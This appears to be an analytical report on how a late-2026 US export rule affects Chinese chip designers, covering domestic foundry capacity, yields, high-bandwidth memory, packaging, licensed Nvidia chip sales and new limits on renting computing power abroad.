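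Time may be a greater obstacle. Suppose a company starts adapting a fairly simple chip for 28 nm in December 2026 and needs nine months for design, three for manufacturing and three for testing. It would have a product in March 2028. Car chips take longer because they have to pass tests for heat, vibration and years of use.

Even changing only the packaging supplier can interrupt supply. Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese designer of AI processors, lost its packaging service in November 2024 and resumed with another supplier only after February 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU maker Iluvatar CoreX seeks 475 million in Hong Kong listing* (2025). The switch took about three months, even though the company did not have to redesign the processor.

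Even a slow licence decision would probably come sooner than a redesigned chip, so a company with a phone or television chip would usually do better to apply and wait than to start a redesign at once. Redesigning for 28 nm makes more sense when the chip is simple, will sell for many years and can lose some features. For an AI processor, a licence is unlikely and a 28 nm chip would be too weak, so the designer's best chance of making a competitive chip is a foundry in China.

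## Moving production to foundries in China

A Chinese designer can have a 7 nm-class chip made in China, but few new customers will get wafers before the second half of 2027. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry with such a process in large-scale production, and its factories were already nearly full when Samsung and TSMC reportedly stopped shipping. An AI processor usually also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies have only begun to make.

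Chinese foundries deliver to Chinese customers without waiting for a US licence. Producing the chips may still violate US rules, because these foundries also use American machines. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably violated the rules in producing its Ascend AI processors, and that anyone who used them ran a legal risk. A designer that sells only in China may accept that risk, but one that relies on American design software or foreign customers has more to lose.

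### What Chinese foundries can make

SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is about a quarter more than TSMC's 7 nm process, but half as many as the version of TSMC's 3 nm process that Nvidia is adopting. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 3 nm phone processor, would roughly double in area if SMIC made it.

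Huawei uses N+3 for the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that TechInsights took apart in late 2025. TechInsights called it the most advanced product of Chinese chipmaking so far, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). A teardown found that the chip is still much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Some articles call N+3 a 7 nm process and others a 5 nm one, so a headline about Chinese 5 nm production may refer to N+3 rather than a newer process. Epoch AI expects N+4, the successor to N+3, to increase transistor density by about 20%, and doubts that SMIC will get beyond the 5 nm class this decade.

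Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, is preparing a 7 nm line at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. It planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, using equipment from suppliers including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, a Reuters story. Three people told Reuters that Huawei is working with Hua Hong on the process, according to The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*. No one seems to have reported whether the line has reached its target.

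Nikkei's sources say several chipmakers linked to Huawei also plan to make advanced chips, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Huawei is also building its own factories, some of which US controls do not cover, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Neither report gives an output figure for these plants.

### How many advanced wafers China produces

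SMIC doesn't publish its advanced capacity, and outside estimates vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. But according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), Nikkei's sources in February 2026 put the whole country's advanced output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month.

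The two figures may not measure the same thing. Capacity is what a factory could process, and a new line can take many months to reach it. Nikkei's sources may also have left out some lines that SemiAnalysis counted. Even so, a gap of more than two to one is too large to resolve by averaging, and nobody seems to have published a newer count. A figure between about 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month is plausible for late 2026.

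Targets vary just as widely. Nikkei's sources gave a target of 100,000 wafers within one to two years, and some of them added another 500,000 by 2030. The bank UBS understood that China was aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 a month by the end of 2027, according to a quotation in Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm class logic chips*. UBS referred only to "advanced" capacity, which might include 14 nm lines.

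Advanced wafers are a small part of what SMIC makes. The company reported a total capacity equivalent to 1.117 million 8-inch wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026. That equals about 496,000 of the larger 12-inch wafers that advanced lines use, so even SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be about an eighth of the total.

SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity during the quarter, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (Economic Observer, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on where orders returning from abroad could go. Three months earlier, SMIC was using 93.7% and already raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Hua Hong's listed company ran at 102.9% of capacity, and its chairman, Bai Peng, said it could not meet at least half of the orders it received.

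Those figures mostly concern older processes, so even a designer that goes back to 28 nm may have to wait for capacity in China. Hua Hong is adding some capacity with a new plant in Wuxi designed to make 55,000 wafers a month, according to 陈 (2026), in *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线*. But the plant will make speciality chips such as power controllers, not AI or phone processors.

### Making 7 nm chips with older machines

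A lithography machine prints circuit patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths let it print lines closer together. The best machines use 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export restrictions stop it from selling them to China. SMIC uses older machines with 193 nm light, which cannot print lines much closer than 80 nm apart in one exposure. The finest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart, so these machines need more than one exposure to print them.

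The foundry gets round this by printing the pattern in parts. It prints every second line, 80 nm apart, and etches those lines into the wafer. Then it coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. For still finer features, it can print temporary lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. This doubles the density of the pattern, and doing it twice quadruples the density.

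TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018, before SMIC did, so the method can work at scale. TSMC later adopted EUV as its chips got denser, while SMIC, without it, has to add more and more steps.

Each extra exposure takes machine time. If a chip has ten layers that an EUV machine could print in one pass each, and an older machine needs three passes per layer, the factory needs thirty passes instead of ten. A machine of the same speed would then handle a third as many wafers. The factory also needs more masks and more etching and cleaning equipment.

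Each extra pass also adds a chance of ruining a chip. If each pass in this example spoiled 1% of the chips, about 90% would survive ten passes and about 74% would survive thirty.

Alignment is another difficulty. In a pattern with 20 nm gaps between its lines, a second exposure that lands 1.5 nm off leaves gaps of 18.5 nm on one side and 21.5 nm on the other, which can slow a circuit or cause a short. Export rules also set their limit on alignment accuracy at roughly 1.5 nm. ASML is not allowed to sell China its most accurate older-type machines, which align to within less than 1 nm, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. China's own lithography machines can handle only processes down to about 28 nm.

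### From a wafer to usable AI chips

Huawei's Ascend 950 shows how few processors come out of a wafer. It combines two dies of about 400 mm² each. No one outside SMIC knows its yield, but Epoch AI worked through a case in which 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² Kirin phone processor work. If defects fall randomly, the working share of a die with area A is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. A 70% yield at 137 mm² means about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The calculation for the Ascend then runs as follows:

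1. A 12-inch wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm².
2. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 35% of them work, which leaves about 50.
3. Each processor needs two dies, so the wafer supplies 25 processors.
4. If packaging succeeds 80% of the time, the rate Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, about 20 are usable.

A thousand wafers would therefore give some 20,000 processors. This figure depends heavily on the assumed share of working phone dies. If only half of them worked, 13% of the Ascend dies would work, and a wafer would give fewer than eight processors. The formula somewhat underestimates the number of usable processors, though, because a die with a small fault can sometimes still be used. A supply-chain source told Economic Observer that designers sort out processors that fall short of the full specification and sell them with some parts switched off.

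Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If each wafer yields 20 of them, that takes 53,000 wafers over the year, or 4,400 a month. If each yields eight, it takes about 11,000 a month. Both amounts would fit within even Nikkei's low estimate of Chinese output.

Huawei's phones may be a large part of why advanced wafers are so scarce. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If 40 million used a 137 mm² processor with a 70% yield, they would take over 10,000 wafers a month, more than twice as many as the Ascend chips would at the same defect rate. Together, the two products would use three-quarters of a monthly supply of 20,000 wafers before any other designer got one.

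### Who gets the capacity

The foundries publish no breakdown by customer. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Lin Meibing, chief analyst at the Chinese semiconductor outlet ICTIME, told Economic Observer that foundries had assigned nearly all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity would arrive only in the second half.

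Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI computing output. According to the supply-chain source, Huawei should still deliver the most Chinese AI chips in 2027, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with the rest split among many companies. Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu said on 19 November that the company was training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips, and that he expected computing power in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

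Some smaller designers had to move production to China long before November. The US put Cambricon on the Entity List in 2022 and Biren in 2023, which cut them off from TSMC. Biren now buys manufacturing and packaging in China, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Reuters linked Biren to Hua Hong's new 7 nm line as an early user. MetaX, another designer of AI processors, has a nearly complete domestic supply chain for its C600 series, the supply-chain source said.

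Other companies are less far along. Enflame said it was working with Chinese partners to develop data-centre chips on a domestic supply chain, which suggests that part of the move is still to come. Iluvatar CoreX mentioned only close partnerships with domestic suppliers. Both companies had good reason to sound reassuring, because their statements came out just after Enflame's shares had fallen 20% in a day. Several Chinese AI chip companies had still been using Samsung and TSMC, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026).

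Baidu has the dies it bought from Samsung in 2024, which gives it time to find a foundry for its newer chips. ByteDance seems to have no such reserve. If its dies cover 330 mm², only 42% would work at the defect rate in the Ascend example. The 350,000 processors it hoped for would then need about 4,700 wafers, instead of the 2,800 estimated for Samsung. Over a year, that is fewer than 400 wafers a month. SMIC could easily make that many, but other customers have already booked the line.

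Xiaomi has a harder choice, because no Chinese foundry offers a 3 nm process. If SMIC made a version of its phone processor, the chip would be about twice as large and use more power, and phones using it would compete with phones that contain MediaTek's newest chips. Large car chips could be made in China, but many of the dies would be defective. Nio's driving processor, which has more than 50 billion transistors, would cover at least 440 mm² on N+3, and at the same defect rate fewer than a third of the dies would work. Analysts at the Chinese broker Shenwan Hongyuan wrote on 23 November that the state of China's advanced processes would limit domestic substitutes for driving chips in the short term.

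Small chips have better prospects. The signal processors in high-speed optical links for data centres contain only a few billion transistors, but they often use 7 nm or 5 nm processes, so their designers also lost the transistor-count route. A small die is less likely to have a defect, and a modest number of wafers yields many chips. The 7 nm signal processors look like the easiest advanced chips to move to Chinese foundries.

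Some advanced chips can stay at foreign foundries without a licence. According to Economic Observer, a Chinese designer can ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, and a foreign foundry can go on making it if BIS finds that it is uncontrolled. ASR Microelectronics, which designs wireless chips, told investors on 19 November that its chips with a BIS classification were in production as normal. SigmaStar, which designs video-surveillance chips, said the same of its existing advanced chips and was applying for classifications of new ones. A designer with no classification for a new phone or car chip still has to wait.

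A product director at a Shenzhen chip company told Economic Observer that moving a design from a foreign foundry to a Chinese one often takes months. Some Chinese designers are still competing for production slots at Samsung, according to the supply-chain source, so they evidently don't consider Chinese foundries a full replacement.

### High-bandwidth memory

Lin considers HBM a worse bottleneck for Chinese AI chips than advanced wafers. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about Huawei. It estimates how many Ascends each source of memory can support in 2026:

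| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the total uses Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

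Half of the processors do without HBM, but their memory is slower. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. At those speeds, the 950PR can read a 70-gigabyte language model at most 23 times a second and the 950DT at most 57 times, the same as Nvidia's H20. Huawei aims the 950PR at the stage in which a model takes in a user's question, because that stage depends more on calculation and less on memory speed.

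Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects these stacks to run out in 2026. Buying more abroad would be difficult even without the controls, because Nvidia and foreign cloud companies have booked nearly all 2027 output of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, according to Lin.

That leaves ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory. It began making HBM3E in small quantities by August, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October it was planning to start regular production within two months, according to a Reuters story cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). The same story said that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT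 needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips.

Starting production with such a low yield is unusual. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, saw it as a sign of how short of memory China is. An earlier ZDNet Korea report said that even CXMT's older HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026 (Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). Both reports could have been accurate when published, but they give reason not to treat announced production as dependable supply.

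CXMT can afford to expand. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times the figure a year earlier. But high memory prices give it a reason to hold back, because ordinary memory sells well and a far larger share of the chips on each wafer presumably work.

SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a processor, so wafers CXMT starts in December 2026 would reach customers around May 2027.

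Designers other than Huawei get little of this HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of the HBM from XMC, which makes a tenth as much. If that is enough for 240,000 of Huawei's processors, the remaining quarter of CXMT's output would be enough for about 70,000 similar ones, shared among Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Biren and all the others.

Moving production to China can therefore make it harder for a designer to get memory. A designer whose chip qualified for export could get HBM from Samsung already packaged with the processor, but a designer whose processor is made by SMIC has to find its own HBM.

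### Packaging

Advanced packaging is a smaller problem. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. The combined revenue of China's listed packaging companies rose 28% in the third quarter, according to the broker China Securities. JCET has raised its planned investment for 2026 from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan, mostly for advanced packaging.

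The equipment is also easier to get. Epoch AI found that US controls exclude much of the equipment packagers need to align and bond chips, but cover American machines for making the vertical connections through a stack. Chinese companies are also developing their own HBM assembly tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

Packaging can make up for part of SMIC's disadvantage. Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips in each of the next two generations, and Epoch AI attributes most of the planned gain to larger dies or more dies per package. But a failure during packaging wastes everything in the package, including scarce HBM, so an 80% success rate would mean losing a fifth of the memory.

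Huawei also plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another. It reports that its first stacked phone processor, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area. The technique will not reach its Ascend AI chips until 2030 because large, hot dies are much harder to stack. It therefore cannot help designers who lost a foreign foundry in November.

### Does the halt speed up China's chip industry?

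Many Chinese investors and analysts expect designers to move production to foundries in China. In the week the new US rule took effect, shares in Chinese chip manufacturers rose 8.5% while those of chip designers fell more than 13%, according to CFi's *美国新规压制设计端 制造端国产替代加速* (2026). Brokers expected orders to return to SMIC. By 1 December the rally had spread to equipment and memory makers, packaging companies and Huawei's suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

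Share prices only show what investors expect, but losing access to TSMC could plausibly help Chinese foundries improve. A designer that can use TSMC has little reason to help SMIC solve its problems or to pay more for a worse chip, but a designer without that option has to do both. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese customers supplied 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter, when its profit more than doubled. The same pressure gives Chinese toolmakers a chance. Hua Hong has now used SiCarrier's machines to develop its 7 nm process, whereas before the controls a foundry would probably not have risked an advanced line on them when it could buy proven foreign ones.

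The opposing argument is that SMIC already had more orders than it could fill. Its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said on 13 November, before BIS published the rule, that popular machines took 16 to 24 months to arrive and scarce ones took longer. As a result, SMIC's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter, from an average of about $2 billion a quarter in 2025, based on the annual total in Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. SMIC had money but could not get the machines, so more money from stranded designers would not have helped much.

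Extra demand can slow a foundry's progress by displacing the test wafers it runs to study defects and improve its yield. Zhao also said that SMIC had cut back on engineering and research wafers in the third quarter to fill urgent orders for the power and control chips used around AI processors. Someone in the foundry business told Economic Observer that factories normally keep about 5% of their capacity for such work, so a factory that draws on that reserve has almost no slack left.

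Those who expect the halt to help China can answer that equipment delays are temporary. Based on the delivery times Zhao gave, the popular machines that Chinese foundries ordered in 2025 should arrive by the end of 2027, and guaranteed customers make it safer to order more. An analyst told Yicai Global that the curbs could speed up Chinese manufacturing, but also expected them to hurt designers' results in the short term, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

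However, SMIC already had guaranteed customers. It was predicting that AI chip supply would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). When a production line is already full, another customer does not increase the number of wafers it processes or help its engineers learn from them faster. US and Dutch controls on chipmaking machines had also given China its main reason to develop its own tools well before November.

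For the first half of 2027, the evidence clearly favours the sceptics. Wafer capacity is already committed, the new machines have not arrived and CXMT's HBM yield is poor, so the halt mostly raises prices and determines which designers go without chips. The halt could matter more in later years, particularly if customers who once had TSMC as an alternative now accept chips from lines with unproven Chinese equipment. Hua Hong's 7 nm line is the best early test of whether they will, but nobody has published its yield.

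## Buying or renting chips instead of making them

A phone maker that cannot get its own processor made can buy a comparable one from MediaTek or Qualcomm, both approved designers, without waiting for a US licence. Most carmakers can likewise buy driving chips from Nvidia. AI companies are worse off because Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China, and the November 2026 rule also limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad.

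### Phone makers

Xiaomi would not need a new supplier because it uses its own processors in only a few models and already buys the rest from Qualcomm and MediaTek. In May 2025, the week Xiaomi launched its XRING O1 processor, Qualcomm announced a multi-year agreement to supply top processors for Xiaomi's premium phones. Even the O1 relies on a separate MediaTek modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network.

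Huawei is the main phone maker that cannot rely on these suppliers. It is on the Entity List, and in May 2024 the US government revoked the licence that had let Qualcomm sell it some older phone chips.

Buying may even save money. Xiaomi said in May 2025 that it had spent 13.5 billion yuan on the XRING project and expected to spend 6 billion that year. If, for example, a top processor costs 1,100 yuan to buy and 600 yuan to manufacture, Xiaomi would have to put its own chip in 12 million phones a year to recover 6 billion yuan. A few premium models are unlikely to sell that many.

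Xiaomi would lose some control by buying processors. With its own chip, it can match the camera circuits and AI unit to its software and decide when a new generation is ready. Qualcomm and MediaTek set the release dates for their processors, and Oppo and Vivo can buy the same ones. Xiaomi's bargaining position is also weaker because both suppliers know that its own chip may be stuck at the foundry.

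A company that delays its chip still has to pay the designers. At Xiaomi's 2025 rate of spending, a six-month delay would cost about 3 billion yuan. Oppo instead closed its chip unit, Zeku, which had about 3,000 employees, in May 2023. Oppo still sells phones with other companies' processors, but it would have to rebuild a team to design its own again.

### Carmakers

Even an approved designer's driving chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's Orin, which many Chinese cars use, is well below that. Nvidia rates it at 254 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is at most 2,032. Samsung makes Orin on an 8 nm process, so Chinese carmakers can still get Samsung-made driving chips if Nvidia designed them. The newer Thor is closer to the limit. Nvidia advertises about 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the robotics version, but that speed is for data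 with many zeros, and BIS doesn't count it. The speed on ordinary data is half that, so the TPP is about 4,140.

Qualcomm's most powerful car chip may need an export licence. The Chinese carmaker Leapmotor has advertised 1,280 trillion operations a second for a pair of these chips. If each chip performs 640 trillion ordinary 8-bit operations a second, its TPP is 5,120 and it needs a licence. If the figure includes operations on zeros, as Nvidia's does, the TPP is only 2,560. A carmaker should ask Qualcomm for the chip's export classification before designing a car around it.

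A carmaker that goes back to bought chips gives up the savings from designing its own. Nio used four Orins in each car before it designed the NX9031, and its chief executive, William Li, has said the change saves about 10,000 yuan a car. At 100,000 cars a year, that is 1 billion yuan annually. Nio would also have to adapt its driving software and test the new computer in the car, so a switch makes more sense for a future model than for one already on sale.

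Buying from a Chinese designer such as Horizon Robotics does not avoid the problem, because its advanced chips fall under the same presumption as Nio's.

### Which AI chips can Chinese companies buy?

The case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, are too powerful to qualify and still face a presumption of denial.

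TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and eligible chips go to the United States before they continue to China. The US government also charges a 25% tariff on their arrival in the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The tariff on a chip valued at $27,000 would be $6,750.

Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and Washington approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD.

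Chips approved for sale to China have not necessarily been delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". AMD applied to sell 600,000 chips and won approval for 300,000, but had not shipped them by 20 November, according to Caixin's *AMD遭做空股价跌近8% 美众议院披露其对华芯片出口数据* (2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and that its forecast included no sales of them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

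Beijing had been holding back the H200 as well, to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In August it let in limited numbers under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States was understood to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' sources.

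| Chips | US terms | Beijing's position | Sales in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Case-by-case licences, 25% tariff | Limited imports | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Nvidia H20 | Licence | Discouraged since 2025 | Covered by the same halt, as a Hopper chip |
| AMD chips | 300,000 approved | No published limit found | Approved chips not shipped by 20 November |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Presumption of denial | Not applicable without a US licence | No lawful sales |

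The chips most likely to arrive quickly are H200s in Hong Kong. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 were in storage there, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. At an assumed $27,000 each, they would total about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter, so either Nvidia sold many of them earlier or the count is too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the licences already name the final buyers, the chips may need only Beijing's permission to cross the border.

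That stock of 600,000 H200s would have about a tenth more computing power, measured by TPP, than all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Huawei says the Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000.

### The new limit on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not import enough chips often rented them in other countries. This was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

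The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule regulates the chips instead. A seller now needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule defines "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million.

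The same test applies if the use changes later. If a data centre in Japan lawfully buys 2,000 H200s for a local customer and then decides to rent them to Tencent, the operator needs a licence at that point. Tencent can't avoid this requirement by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary or reseller, because the rule covers indirect access and depends on the customer's ultimate parent company.

Moving the work to another country would not avoid the limit, which applies to data centres worldwide. Two weeks before the rule took effect, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described how Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was looking to rent Nvidia chips from European cloud companies. A large contract of that kind would now need a licence. The rule deals with exports and with transfers inside foreign countries, so it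 does not seem to cover chips that have never left the United States, though an American cloud company might still refuse the business.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user, are exempt, so ByteDance can keep using overseas chips to run TikTok's recommendations. It cannot use the exemption to train a chatbot. The same processor can do both, so the data-centre operator has to know what its customer is running.

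Under the rule, existing operators above the limit that continue without a licence after 17 February 2027 will "face future export restrictions". A data centre with chips already installed might take that risk, but it would struggle to expand if it could not buy more. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

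Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96. A data centre can therefore rent 757 H200s to Chinese customers without a licence, but not 758. The limits for other chips follow in the same way:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Most chips without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
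| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 222 |

Nvidia's H20 seems not to count at all, because the control covers chips listed in 3A090 and the H20 falls just outside that entry.

The limit applies to computing power at any one time, so a company that would exceed it by renting 7,000 H200s for a week could do the same work within it by renting 700 for ten weeks. This leaves room for smaller projects. DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800s to train its V3 model in 2024. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so 757 H200s could do that work in about five months. But five months is a long time in AI development, and leading models now need far more computing than V3 did.

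Linked data centres count as one, so an operator that shares work between 400 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia has a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. A Chinese company could rent a smaller number of chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but separate copies of a finished model can answer users without exchanging data.

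It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it supplies to all its Chinese customers. Wiley describes the limit as computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H200s from the same data centre, each is below the limit but together they exceed it. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will count them together.

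### Early effects on Chinese AI companies

Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre in the week BIS announced the rule, according to two sources cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, $150 million would rent about 1,900 B200s for three years, nearly six times the limit. The data centre might also have been unable to get the chips, because Indonesia is one of the five countries to which shipments of advanced chips now need a licence unless an American company is buying them.

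Tencent expects delays but has not said how long they will be. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule left every Chinese company with less advanced computing power and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, Associated Press).

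Alibaba said the next day that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Caixin reports that the company has also lowered its short-term growth forecast for its cloud business because of the chip controls. Its capital spending rose 60% in the latest quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan, so a lack of money is not the constraint.

The evidence about Z.ai, another Chinese model developer, is weaker. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) said that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 model, due in November, might not come out until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. But a model due in November should have been nearly finished when BIS published the rule, and existing data centres had another 90 days. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model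 rollouts* (2026) gives another reason for the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for rivals to train models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation.

Some data-centre owners are already dropping risky tenants. In late November DayOne told lenders that it was ending its contracts with a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singaporean company at the centre of a chip-smuggling investigation. The unit had rented 18 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H200s if each needs 1.75 kilowatts including cooling and networking. The United States had also put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, so DayOne had reason to end the contracts even without the new limit. Many similar companies in South-east Asia rent computing power to Chinese customers, and their landlords now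 have to assess the same risks.

Renting banned chips inside China carries a greater legal risk. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had signed a contract for 32 servers with Nvidia B300s in China, though Moonshot disputes the documents behind the report (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If each server holds the usual eight chips, the contract covers 256 B300s, slightly more than the new rule would let a foreign data centre rent out without a licence.

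The loss could grow over the next year. In October the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some of that computing power would have gone to exempt recommender systems or to contracts below the limit, and BIS may license some of the rest. Lau expects Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the longer run, which would leave more of them waiting for capacity at the same Chinese foundries.
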